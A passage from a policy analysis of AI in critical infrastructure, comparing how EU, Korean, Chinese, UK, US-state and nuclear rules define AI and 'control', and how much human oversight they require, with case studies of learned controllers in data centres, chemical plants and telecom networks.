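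A longer-lasting concession exempts high-risk systems that someone in the EU has bought or put into service before December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to the whole type and model, so a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards with no additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are otherwise exempt. That requirement should apply to many systems made for town-owned utilities, if the law treats those utilities as public authorities.

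The exemption matters more for operational technology than for office software, because operators keep the equipment much longer. A private water company could install an AI controller in 2032 that its supplier first sold in 2027 and run it until the mid-2040s without ever being subject to the oversight that Article 14 describes. The main limit on the exemption is that a significant change to a system's design ends it, and suppliers tend to update learned models. Its scope therefore depends heavily on whether retraining a model on new data counts as such a change, which the amendments do not specify.

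### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act regulates "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in one of ten areas. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these areas include energy supply, drinking water production and the safe running of nuclear facilities. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists transport. The ten areas do not include telecommunications.

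The Korean category is simpler than the European one because it does not depend on whether a system is a safety component. An AI system that sets the pressure at a drinking-water plant qualifies if it could significantly affect people's safety, even if the plant could function without it. Deciding what counts as "significantly" still requires judgment. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the science ministry has issued a guideline with criteria and examples for each sector, and a company can ask for a formal ruling, on which the ministry may consult an expert committee.

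According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies responsible for high-impact AI must explain its results, prepare a plan to protect users, document their safety measures and provide "a mechanism for human intervention and supervision". As in Europe, a person must be able to step in but need not approve each action. The act itself gives little detail about which companies in the supply chain have which duties, as IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes, so a utility and its software supplier must consult the decree and the guidelines.

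The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, about US$20,000, and a company that neglects human oversight can be fined only if it disobeys an order to correct the problem. A power company would spend far more than that to keep someone at a screen around the clock. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* reports that, while the decree was still a draft, civil society groups described the regulation as "virtually non-existent" and businesses complained that it would hold back Korean AI.

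China regulates infrastructure mainly through its Cybersecurity Law and its 2021 rules on "critical information infrastructure", which cover sectors such as energy, transport, water, communications and finance. These require operators to secure their systems but not to have a person approve what an AI system does. Amendments in force since 1 January 2026 allow fines of up to 10 million yuan, about US$1.4 million, when a security failure causes such infrastructure to lose its main functions. The closest Chinese equivalent to a rule on autonomy is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. It advises users in key sectors not to rely entirely on AI for decisions and to be able to switch quickly to people or traditional methods after an accident. The government has also encouraged energy companies to adopt AI. A September 2025 plan called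 for at least five specialised large models in industries such as power grids, generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027.

Britain chose in 2023 to leave AI to its existing regulators and had no general AI law at the end of 2025. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 require operators of essential services, including electricity, gas, drinking water and transport, to manage risks to the security of their systems, with fines of up to £17 million. An operator could break these rules by connecting an insecure AI agent to its pumps, but not merely by letting a secure one act without human approval. In May 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance asking companies to manage AI in proportion to its risk, but this added no new obligations.

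| | Infrastructure covered | Must a person approve each action? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity | No, but people must be able to override and stop the AI (from December 2027) | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| South Korea | Energy, drinking water, nuclear and transport, among others | No, but people must be able to intervene | 30 million won |
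| China | Energy, water, transport and communications, among others | No; official advice is not to rely entirely on AI | 10 million yuan, for security failures |
| United Kingdom | Electricity, gas, drinking water and transport, among others | No | £17 million, for security failures |

### Calls for international red lines

Some scientists and politicians want governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses and behaviors of AI that no country would allow. The two most prominent appeals of 2025 do not name autonomous control of infrastructure, though it seems an obvious candidate.

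Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, but left the choice of red lines to the negotiators. The organisers suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, AI systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. Infrastructure appears only in a proposed ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt it through cyber-attacks. None of the suggested limits would bar a utility from letting a well-behaved AI agent run its pumps.

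The following month, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is less directly related to critical infrastructure. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The small neural network that ran a simulated grid better than no controller at all is far less capable than the AI they want to prohibit.

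The Global Call asks for "robust enforcement mechanisms" but does not design any, and limits on AI in infrastructure would be hard to verify. Inspectors who want to know whether a country is training a very large model can look for big data centres and their electricity use. To find out whether AI runs a country's waterworks by itself, they would have to examine the control software at each plant. Few governments would show foreigners how their grids and pumps are connected, because the same information would help an attacker. An operator could also change a setting from "recommend" to "act" as soon as the inspectors left. A promise that each plant can run without AI would be easier to verify, since an operator could switch the AI off while an inspector watched.

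## Where conventional automation ends and AI begins

An inspector can't check whether AI runs a waterworks by itself until someone decides which of the plant's programs are AI. Legislators have mostly borrowed their definition from an earlier law, often one about research or the developers of large models. These definitions can cover control-room equipment that engineers have relied on for decades.

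### Four legal definitions

An American ban could use the federal definition of AI in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), which dates from a 2020 law on coordinating AI research. It could instead use California's definition, which McNerney adopted for SB 1011 in April 2026, or the narrower one that the Montana Legislature wrote for its Right to Compute Act. The EU's AI Act has its own definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply it.

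| | What makes a system AI | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | It makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. It perceives its surroundings, builds a model from what it perceives and uses the model to suggest options | Nothing by name |
| California | It can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that affect the physical or virtual world | Nothing by name |
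| Montana | It makes the same kind of inference and is "machine learning-based" | For infrastructure: software for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, and many tools that communicate in natural language |
| European Union | It makes the same kind of inference with some autonomy, whether or not it goes on learning in use | Systems that only follow rules people wrote, simple predictors, some aids to optimisation |

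The wording overlaps because all four are based on definitions by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The federal text follows the 2019 version, while the others follow the 2023 revision, which introduced the verb "infer".

The federal definition of AI is ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for control equipment. Its first sentence covers any machine that makes a decision affecting the real world in pursuit of a human objective. Its second sentence describes perceiving, building a model and using that model. Congress did not make clear whether a system must do all three to qualify as AI, or whether the second sentence only describes how AI usually works.

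The other definitions depend almost entirely on what "infer" means. The European Commission interprets the word mainly by how developers built the system. They must have used a technique that learns from data or one that reasons from knowledge encoded by experts. The Commission excludes several kinds of software, including basic data processing under fixed rules, a chess program that searches through moves using a hand-written scoring method, and a program that forecasts the temperature by repeating last week's average. It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system falls outside the definition. But it declines to give a complete list, and its guidelines are not binding. California's definition comes with no such explanation.

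The federal wording may soon change. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The order did not immediately change existing legal definitions (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*).

### Ladder logic as a kind of AI

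Specialists have trouble with these definitions too. In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners cite the federal definition of AI, but they begin with a shortened version that leaves out the reference to a model. They then class ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning. On that reading, a single rung of ladder logic that starts a pump when the tank is low and the motor has no fault counts as AI.

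The agencies class controllers running ladder logic as AI. They avoid most of the consequences by concentrating on machine learning, language models and agents, which they consider harder to integrate safely, but some of their recommendations do not repeat that limit. Taken literally, the advice to limit AI control without a person in the loop would apply to nearly every programmable logic controller in the country. The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for "defaulting back to non-AI systems", but in many plants the backup is a controller running ladder logic.

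An engineer will understand the intended distinction between conventional automation and AI, which is good enough for voluntary advice. But if a utility faced a fine, both the utility and the regulator would have every reason to argue over the exact wording.

### Eight systems under each definition

The next table applies each definition to eight systems, from a simple feedback loop to a language-model agent. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings. The Montana column uses the state's rule for infrastructure, including its exclusions.

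| | United States | California | Montana | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop that holds water pressure | Unclear | Probably not | No | No |
| Protective relay that disconnects a faulty line | Unclear | Probably not | No | No |
| Ladder logic that starts and stops pumps | Unclear, though CISA counts it | Probably not | No | No |
| State estimator, which works out a grid's condition from imperfect readings | Probably | Probably | No | Probably not |
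| Model predictive control, which plans ahead using equations | Probably | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |
| Neural-network forecast that feeds automatic dispatch | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Language-model agent that sends commands | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

The feedback loop, the relay and the ladder logic all follow steps that people wrote. The loop works much like a thermostat, and the relay only compares a reading with a threshold. The EU's exclusion for human-written rules covers all three, and Montana's definition doesn't cover any of them because none has learned anything. A California court would probably decide that a device does not infer how to produce an output when an engineer has specified exactly how. The federal result is harder to predict because it depends on whether the definition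 requires a system to build a model. Each device makes a decision that affects the real world, but none builds a model in any ordinary sense. CISA's treatment of ladder logic suggests that model-building is not required.

A state estimator does more. A grid's control centre receives thousands of readings, some of them late, missing or wrong. The estimator finds the voltages and power flows that obey the physics of the network and fit the readings best. It usually does so by choosing values that make this sum as small as possible:

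sum over all meters of [(reading − value the physics predicts) ÷ typical meter error]²

Grid companies have for decades used software called a state estimator, which combines imperfect meter readings into a best estimate of the grid's condition. If two meters on the same line read 100 and 104 megawatts, with typical errors of 1 and 2 megawatts, the best estimate is 100.8 megawatts, ignoring losses along the line, because the more accurate meter gets more weight. The software needs no training, yet it closely fits the federal definition of AI because it takes in readings, builds a model of the grid's present condition and offers people information. California's definition probably covers it too, since it infers in the everyday sense of the word. A conventional estimator should not count as AI in Europe, because the European Commission excludes even physics-based systems that use machine learning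 to estimate some of their parameters.

Model predictive control works out a plan instead of applying a fixed response. A waterworks could use it to decide when to fill its storage tank, with an equation such as:

level next hour = level now + water pumped in − water used

The controller searches for the cheapest pumping schedule for the next 24 hours that keeps the tank between, say, half full and full. It carries out the first hour of that schedule, takes new readings and plans again. Engineers write the controller's equations. They often fit some of the numbers, such as how much water the pump actually delivers, to data from the plant, but few of them would call that machine learning.

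The European Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether model predictive control counts as AI, so a supplier and a regulator could cite them for opposite conclusions. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, and model predictive control is one such method. But they also exclude some systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and they treat long use as a sign that a system is not AI. Oil refineries have used model predictive control for decades.

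In the next case, a neural network forecasts electricity demand and passes the figure to the economic dispatch program, which sends each generator its target without waiting for a person. The forecasting network closely matches the Commission's description of AI that forecasts energy consumption from smart meters, weather and customers' habits. But the Commission excludes from its definition of AI a satellite system that uses machine learning to predict network traffic and then allocates power and bandwidth, provided the system performs about as well as established methods. That system does much the same job as one that predicts electricity demand and then allocates generation.

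The Commission also excludes any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network that forecasts no better than last week's average. That is backwards for safety, because a poor forecasting model connected to automatic dispatch needs more supervision than a good one.

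Montana's definition has a different gap, because it excludes AI that performs "a preparatory task to an assessment relevant to a consequential decision". This could exclude AI that forecasts demand, since a forecast is plainly preparation for dispatch. One could argue, though, that the exclusion doesn't apply because automatic dispatch involves no "assessment".

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained their grid controller this way. Developers can freeze such a controller before connecting it to anything, so that it stops learning and always gives the same output for the same readings. It would still count as AI in the EU, whose definition doesn't require continued learning. It would also be "machine learning-based" in Montana, but an operator there might still seek an exemption by calling the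 adjustment of one valve a "narrow procedural task".

The language-model agent reads operating notes, decides what to do and sends new setpoints to the controllers. Of the systems listed, it most worries supporters of a bar, but Montana's infrastructure rule may not apply to it. The act excludes technology that communicates in natural language to inform people, make recommendations or generate "other content", as long as an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. Zolnikov and his colleagues presumably had chatbots in mind, and a court might well decide that a command to a pump is not "content". But a utility that bought its agent from a major developer would already have such a policy, and so would meet one of the exclusion's two conditions.

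### The Chamber of Commerce and SB 1011

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 1011 would cover "decades of standardized utility technology", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Chamber's examples were the software that manages local power lines and outages, the controls in power stations, and platforms that coordinate small energy sources such as home batteries. The committees had narrowed the bill by then, so the Chamber was objecting to the "infer from the input" wording, not to the February version.

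The Chamber was mostly wrong about power-station controls. These are largely feedback loops, relays and ladder logic, which California's definition probably does not cover, although some stations also use model predictive control.

Its other examples were stronger. Outage software uses customers' calls and meter signals to identify which piece of equipment has failed. If every house beyond one transformer loses power and the houses before it do not, the program locates the fault at the transformer. That is inference by any ordinary standard, and a utility could write the whole program without machine learning. Platforms that coordinate batteries typically combine a forecast with an optimisation program, much like the cases in the table that California's definition probably or certainly covers.

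The definition was added to fix a problem in the February version of the bill, which regulated "automated decision systems". Californian law already defined that term, according to the Senate Privacy Committee, as a process "derived from" machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. In the February bill, as summarised by the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the phrase became "including one derived from". The added words made the listed techniques only examples, so a process could qualify without using any of them. The bill excluded calculators, spam filters and firewalls by name, but the municipal utilities complained that it did not exempt the platforms that run a grid.

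The energy committee's remedy was to switch to the term "artificial intelligence models" and take the definition from existing law. The new term sounds narrower than its definition, which uses the same words as California's general definition of AI and still describes a whole system. The broad wording does little harm in one of the laws it came from, because that law regulates large AI developers, and a utility that runs an outage program is not one. SB 1011 applied to every gas and electricity utility, so the software it covered depended far more on the definition.

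New York City ran into the same problem after its City Council created a task force in 2017 to examine the city's automated decision systems, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). A city agency argued that the proposed definition of these systems might include spreadsheet formulas. After 18 months, the task force had narrowed its goal to deciding which types of system the city should oversee.

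It is unclear how much the breadth of the definition of AI would have mattered in California. Under the bill's May text, a utility would have had to disclose its AI models and file a plan. The utilities commission would have had to set requirements for human review and approval of AI models in general, and specific ones for uses it identified as high-risk, safety-sensitive or operationally important, but it would have decided how demanding those requirements were. For outage software, it could have asked for a short entry in the plan and one engineer's approval before the utility switched the program on. However, violating a commission requirement is a crime in California, according to the May text.

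The Chamber therefore had a good case against the definition but a weaker one against the bill as a whole. McNerney's published reply addressed hallucinations and unmonitored algorithms but not the definition. He could have met much of the Chamber's objection to it by copying the EU's exclusion for systems that follow rules written by people, which would have clearly excluded relays, feedback loops and ladder logic. It would still have been unclear whether the definition covered model predictive control. The Chamber might have opposed the bill anyway, since CalChamber also listed it among AI proposals it considered too costly.

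### Possible repairs

Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that existing definitions of AI are unsuitable for law and that policymakers should write rules that name the sources of the risk they want to reduce, rather than rules based on the term "AI". These sources can be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning, an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as acting on the physical world.

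There are at least five ways to redraw the line between conventional automation and AI in infrastructure. Each would cover some systems that engineers can already predict and contain, and miss others that could do serious damage in unforeseen ways.

#### Whether the system learned its behaviour

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a federal bill, defines AI broadly to include any artificial system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight. That is a fair description of a protective relay. The draft's much narrower definition of an AI model covers a set of numbers that turns inputs into predictions, where those numbers "have been calculated through a machine learning process on training data".

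The tighter version does well on the eight cases, covering the neural networks and the language model inside the agent and leaving out the relay, the ladder logic and the state estimator. Its weak point is the phrase "machine learning". The U.S. Code defines machine learning as an "application of artificial intelligence", so using the phrase to define AI is circular. CISA treats regression, which fits a line or curve to data, as traditional statistics, while many textbooks teach it as the simplest form of machine learning.

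If a ban defined AI by learning from data, it could wrongly cover a PID loop whose three settings a tuning program had chosen from plant data. It would not cover an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, even if that system decided which districts to disconnect in an emergency using several thousand rules that interacted in ways nobody had tested.

An engineer could also copy Dmitruka and Freivalds' decision tree into ladder logic, and the grid would then run on ordinary rules that were originally learned by a machine. A law that defines AI by learning has to specify whether it covers such rules.

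#### Whether engineers can verify it

The legislature could instead exempt any system whose behaviour engineers can check in advance. This would address the worry about unfamiliar conditions more directly, and it would reward suppliers for building controllers that people can analyse. The check is easy for simple equipment. A ladder-logic program with 20 on-off inputs and no memory has 2²⁰ possible combinations of inputs, or about a million, and a computer can test them all. A controller that reads 20 gauges, each with 1,000 distinguishable values, has 10⁶⁰ combinations, which is far too many to test.

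Engineers then have to rely on mathematical proof or on testing a sample of cases. As a rule of thumb, if a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one action in a million goes wrong, they would need about three million tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble real conditions, which nobody has a complete list of.

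A strict verification rule would wrongly cover a refinery's model predictive controller that had worked well for 20 years, because engineers could not prove how it would behave in every state of a complicated plant. The rule would also fail to cover a learned voltage controller that had passed the wrong test. The Spanish grid passed its standard security test on the morning of the 2025 blackout, so a controller that engineers had verified only against that test could still have let voltage rise out of control.

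#### What the system may do

A rule could be based only on what the software is permitted to do, regardless of its design. For instance, any system could adjust water pressure between 4.5 and 5.5 bar but would need human approval to go outside that range. The great advantage is that the operator can enforce the limit outside the AI, in a conventional controller that rejects any setpoint beyond the range. An inspector could test the controller in an afternoon without any knowledge of neural networks.

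A rule based on the size of each permission would wrongly cover the relays that disconnect whole blocks of customers when frequency falls, which must act before a person could approve it. It would also miss a system that holds many small permissions. Suppose a supplier's AI manages 200,000 home batteries and may change each one's output by 5 kilowatts. Together, those changes could amount to 1,000 megawatts, about half the generation that Spain lost in the three disconnections that began its grid's collapse. A sensible limit would therefore have to apply to the total that one model or supplier controls.

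#### How much harm it could do

The EU's "safety component" test and the May version of SB 1011 both classify systems partly by the harm they could cause. This focuses effort on the most dangerous systems, and it doesn't become outdated when developers invent a new technique. But a test based only on harm would wrongly cover a detector that shuts off a waterworks' chlorine when it senses a leak, because the possible harm is severe, even though waiting for approval would make it worse.

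The test can also miss systems whose errors hurt people only after passing through several other systems, such as the grid-imbalance forecaster that the European Commission left out of its high-risk class. If the law also counted indirect harm, almost any program in a control room could qualify.

#### Whether it was already there

Exempting existing systems would address the Chamber's complaint most directly. Utilities would not have to justify equipment they have used for decades, and the legislature would not have to define that equipment. But a system's age is a poor guide to its risk. If a utility replaced a worn-out relay with a new one at the same settings, the ban could apply to the new relay. Yet the exemption would protect a reinforcement-learning controller connected the week before the deadline, and perhaps its later retrained versions.

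It would be safer to exempt specific functions, such as fault protection, automatic reclosing and gas shut-off, regardless of when the equipment was installed, as long as the device follows fixed rules. The legislature would have to keep the list up to date, and drafters can easily miss things. The February version of SB 1011, for example, exempted calculators but not reclosers.

These tests work better together than separately. The learning test could determine which systems the law covers, while the operator's duties would depend on what it lets a covered system do and what harm the system could cause. The law would then cover the reinforcement-learning controller and the language-model agent, but not the relay, the feedback loop, the ladder logic, the state estimator or most model predictive control.

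A definition based on learned behaviour would still exclude the expert system with thousands of rules, leaving it to ordinary engineering regulation. The definition would also be difficult to apply when a neural network produces the forecast but a separate program, which does not use machine learning, dispatches the generators. If the law examined each program separately, the utility could truthfully report that no AI was controlling its power stations.

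## What counts as control

A law that covered only AI that "controls" equipment could miss a forecasting network that feeds automatic dispatch, even if it defined AI perfectly. Legislators have used several phrases for control, which differ a good deal in what they cover.

### Six kinds of influence

At the waterworks, AI could affect the main pump in at least six ways:

1. Informing a person. The AI predicts that demand will peak at six on Saturday evening, and the control-room operator decides what to do about it.
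2. Recommending an action. The AI suggests raising the pressure from 5 to 5.2 bar before the peak, and the operator types in the new value or ignores it.
3. Choosing a setpoint. The AI enters 5.2 bar itself. The PLC still works out the motor speed, and can reject a value outside its permitted range.
4. Issuing a command. The AI sets the motor speed directly, so it has taken over the PLC's job.
5. Rewriting control logic. The AI changes the PLC's program so that the pump starts when the tank is 40% full, where it used to start at 60%.
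6. Deciding when a safety system acts. The AI judges whether a chlorine reading means a leak or a faulty detector.

Most uses that CISA and its partners list are of the first two kinds, but the small models inside some PLCs go beyond them.

The list runs roughly from the least direct influence to the most direct, but more direct influence is not always more dangerous. An AI that may only choose setpoints within a narrow range can do little harm, while a false report that the tank is full could lead someone to stop the pumps. It also matters whether a person or a machine receives the information. If a learned model estimates the chlorine level from other readings and sends the estimate straight to the dosing controller, the model only supplies information, but the controller acts on it without a person checking it first.

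An AI that writes control logic can affect equipment long after it has stopped being used. Siemens already sells an assistant that drafts PLC code for engineers to check. Once an engineer has approved and installed the code, a pump will follow it for years without anyone approving it again, even if the operator switches the assistant off.

The risk of letting an AI control a safety system depends largely on whether it can only trigger an action or can also block one. An AI that can shut off the chlorine but cannot stop the ordinary detector from doing so can at worst cause an unnecessary shutdown, while one that can overrule the detector could leave the gas flowing during a leak. A power grid has no safe state, so even an AI that can only trigger actions is risky there.

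### What the legal phrases cover

Montana's Right to Compute Act applies where AI controls a facility "in whole or in part". "In part" could mean part of the facility, such as one pump out of ten, or part of the work of controlling it, such as choosing a setpoint that a PLC then holds. Either way, the phrase covers AI that chooses setpoints or sends commands. It is a poor fit for AI that only makes recommendations, because the person who accepts a recommendation controls the pump.

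The act's second condition is that the AI must make, or be a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision". "Substantial factor" can plainly cover recommendations. An operator could therefore admit that an AI adviser was a substantial factor in every decision at the plant, but still write no risk policy by arguing that the AI controlled no part of the plant.

The phrase "consequential decision" is undefined, and its earlier use in Colorado could make the section almost useless. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which has similar exclusions for chatbots, firewalls and calculators, used the phrase for decisions about whether a consumer gets such things as a job, a loan or housing. If a Montana court adopted that meaning, a pump setpoint would never qualify, because it is not a decision about a particular person. A court would probably avoid a reading that left a section on infrastructure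 with no effect, but an operator could argue for it.

Some of the Montana act's exclusions closely resemble a list in Article 6 of the EU's AI Act but omit one condition. In the EU, AI that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions can be exempt from the high-risk rules only if it is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The Montana act also excludes AI intended to "improve the result of a previously completed human activity". If an engineer writes tomorrow's pumping schedule and an AI system rewrites it overnight to save electricity, the operator could say that the AI merely improved finished work. Another exclusion covers "networking" technologies, which a telephone company might apply to AI that routes its traffic.

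California's SB 833 was much broader, covering any AI that a state agency used to "operate, manage, oversee, or control access to" critical infrastructure. These verbs describe what the agency does with the AI's help, so even software that only informs people could qualify if the agency used it to oversee a dam or a road.

The next table shows whether each of the three phrases covers each of the six kinds of influence. The entries are interpretations, and the middle column assumes that a court would treat the decision as consequential and no exclusion applies.

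| | "Controlled in whole or in part" (Montana) | "Substantial factor" in a decision (Montana) | "Operate, manage, oversee, or control access to" (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs a person | No | Sometimes | Probably |
| Recommends an action | Probably not | Usually | Yes |
| Chooses a setpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Issues a command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rewrites control logic | Unclear once the AI is switched off | Yes | Probably |
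| Decides when a safety system acts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The breadth of SB 833 mattered less than it appears to, because the main duty it imposed was for a person to approve "any plan or action proposed" by the AI before execution. Forecasts don't propose plans or actions, so an agency would only have needed someone to monitor the forecasting system. Recommendations already take effect only when a person acts on them. The duty would have changed practice most where AI chose setpoints or sent commands, but those are also the cases where an agency could most easily have used the exception for disruption.

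The phrase "control access to" brought in security software, such as an AI system that blocks suspicious logins to a control centre. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced a text of the bill that excluded firewalls and identity-checking tools from the definition of an automated decision system but not from the separate definition of AI, and the bill covered any system that met either definition. Taken literally, it would have required a person to give approval before the software blocked each intruder, unless the agency invoked the exception.

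### Who may move a reactor's controls

American nuclear regulation has had a more exact rule for decades. A company may let only operators licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) manipulate a reactor's controls. Federal regulations define controls as equipment whose manipulation "directly affects the reactivity or power level of the reactor". Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing, steady or dying away. Control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, are the obvious example of such equipment.

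A second rule in the eCFR covers equipment that is not part of the controls but may affect reactivity or power. In a common type of reactor, for instance, opening a steam valve wider cools the water that returns to the core, which raises the reactor's power. Staff may use such equipment only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. A third rule requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. A plant with a single reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift.

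The definition depends on physical effect, so it applies to any technology, but some companies have still misread it. Trainees must perform at least five significant control manipulations on the reactor before they can get a licence, and in 1997 the NRC warned companies that some had made mistakes about which equipment counted.

The older rule restricts who may work the controls, but it has never required a person to approve every movement of the rods. A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when a reading crosses a limit. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rule does prevent load following, in which a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. Unlike other power stations, a reactor under this rule cannot respond directly to automatic generation control, so someone has to ask its operators to change the output.

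So a fixed automatic response inside the plant is acceptable, but automatically carrying out an outsider's commands is not. This distinction is useful for AI agents that work from a supplier's cloud, and it applies whether or not the software learned its behaviour.

The NRC has since relaxed the rule for new designs. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the agency approved Part 53, an optional set of rules for new commercial reactors, on 25 March 2026. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* keeps the ban on unlicensed people at the controls but lets staff use equipment that indirectly affects the reactor while a licensed operator monitors the plant. The older rule required the operator's consent. In the terms used for AI, this replaces prior approval with live supervision.

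The other change permits load following as long as a licensed operator, an automatic protection system with extra-cautious limits, or "an automated control system" can immediately refuse a demand that would threaten safety. One automatic system can therefore be the only check on another, and the requirement for an operator to monitor indirect changes does not apply during load following. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as any device or system that wholly or partly accomplishes a task, which would include a neural network as well as a relay. The NRC would still have to license the plant's design.

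In May 2026 the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* says applicants could include "off site or autonomous operation". One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine. The proposal would keep the ability to start a manual shutdown immediately, as well as an old rule that in emergencies a suitably licensed person must approve any departure from the plant's licence in advance.

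The NRC gives people a smaller role because some new reactors are meant to stay within safety limits even if nobody does anything. Perkins Coie, another law firm, describes a class of plants under Part 53 that meet the safety criteria without relying on human action. This argument depends on the plant's design rather than the quality of its controller. A modest version of it could apply to a waterworks with an independent float switch and gas detector, but not to a power grid.

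According to the Federal Register notice, the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license "any individuals" who manipulate a reactor's controls. That wording leaves it unclear how the requirement applies to a plant where only software moves the control rods.

### From advice to direct control

Operators in several industries have already let learned models act on equipment. Google's data centres are the best-known case. They are part of the information technology sector, which the US government classes as critical, and their servers overheat if the cooling fails.

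In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended ways to save energy on cooling. According to ITOps Times, Google's staff found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could do it directly. In August 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the system was now carrying out its own recommendations in several data centres.

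Every five minutes the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used neural networks to predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It then chose the combination that would use the least energy within safety limits, ITWeb reported. The data centre's local control system checked each action before carrying it out. Other safeguards included an estimate of the AI's uncertainty, continuous monitoring and automatic failover to a backup. The energy saving rose from 12% at first to about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*.

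One decision every five minutes is 288 a day, so the staff understandably wanted to stop carrying them out by hand. They kept some control because they still supervised the system and conventional equipment could still veto its decisions. A law based only on whether AI "controlled" the cooling would treat this arrangement the same as one with no veto.

DeepMind and Google later tried reinforcement learning on ordinary buildings with Trane, a building-systems company. Mankowitz (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the sites as a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The trials compared the learned controller with Trane's existing one on the live equipment, and the learned controller kept the buildings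 comfortable about as reliably. The survey treats the results as evidence from two experiments, not from a lasting rollout. It does not classify Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it was. This classification could matter to a regulator whose rule named particular techniques.

A Japanese chemical plant has used a learned controller for longer. In January 2022 Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, connected one to the valves of a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Staff had worked the valves by hand because conventional feedback loops could not keep the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa trained the controller on a simulator and checked it against past operating data before letting it act. The controller ran the column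 for 35 days. The plant's owner, now called ENEOS Materials, adopted it permanently in March 2023 after about a year of use, and Yokogawa reported that steam use and carbon emissions were about 40% lower than under manual control.

The Yokogawa trial is impressive, but 35 days without a serious failure are weak evidence about rare failures. If each day counts as an independent test, the 3/*n* rule of thumb gives 95% confidence only that the chance of a serious failure is below about 9% a day. A full year without one would bring the figure below 1% a day. The trial's 40% saving is relative to people working valves by hand, whereas Trane's existing controller was already automatic.

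TM Forum, a telecommunications industry association, grades networks by how much of their operation is automated, from level 0, where people do everything, to level 5, where the network runs itself in all conditions. At level 3, software monitors the network and carries out changes, while people still share in the analysis and decisions. At level 4, software also makes the decisions, and people mainly set its goals. China Mobile, among others, aimed to reach level 4 by 2025. Companies that report reaching level 4 often mean that they have done so for particular tasks, such as locating faults or putting radio equipment to sleep at night.

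The scale measures how the work is divided, not how much damage a mistake could do. In July 2022 staff at Rogers, a Canadian telephone company, removed a filter from some of its routers, and the resulting flood of routing data overwhelmed the core of the network. More than 12 million customers lost service, some for over a day. AI played no part, but a level 4 network could allow software to make such a change by itself. A network could earn the same grade for letting software put a single radio mast to sleep, which would do far less harm if it went wrong.

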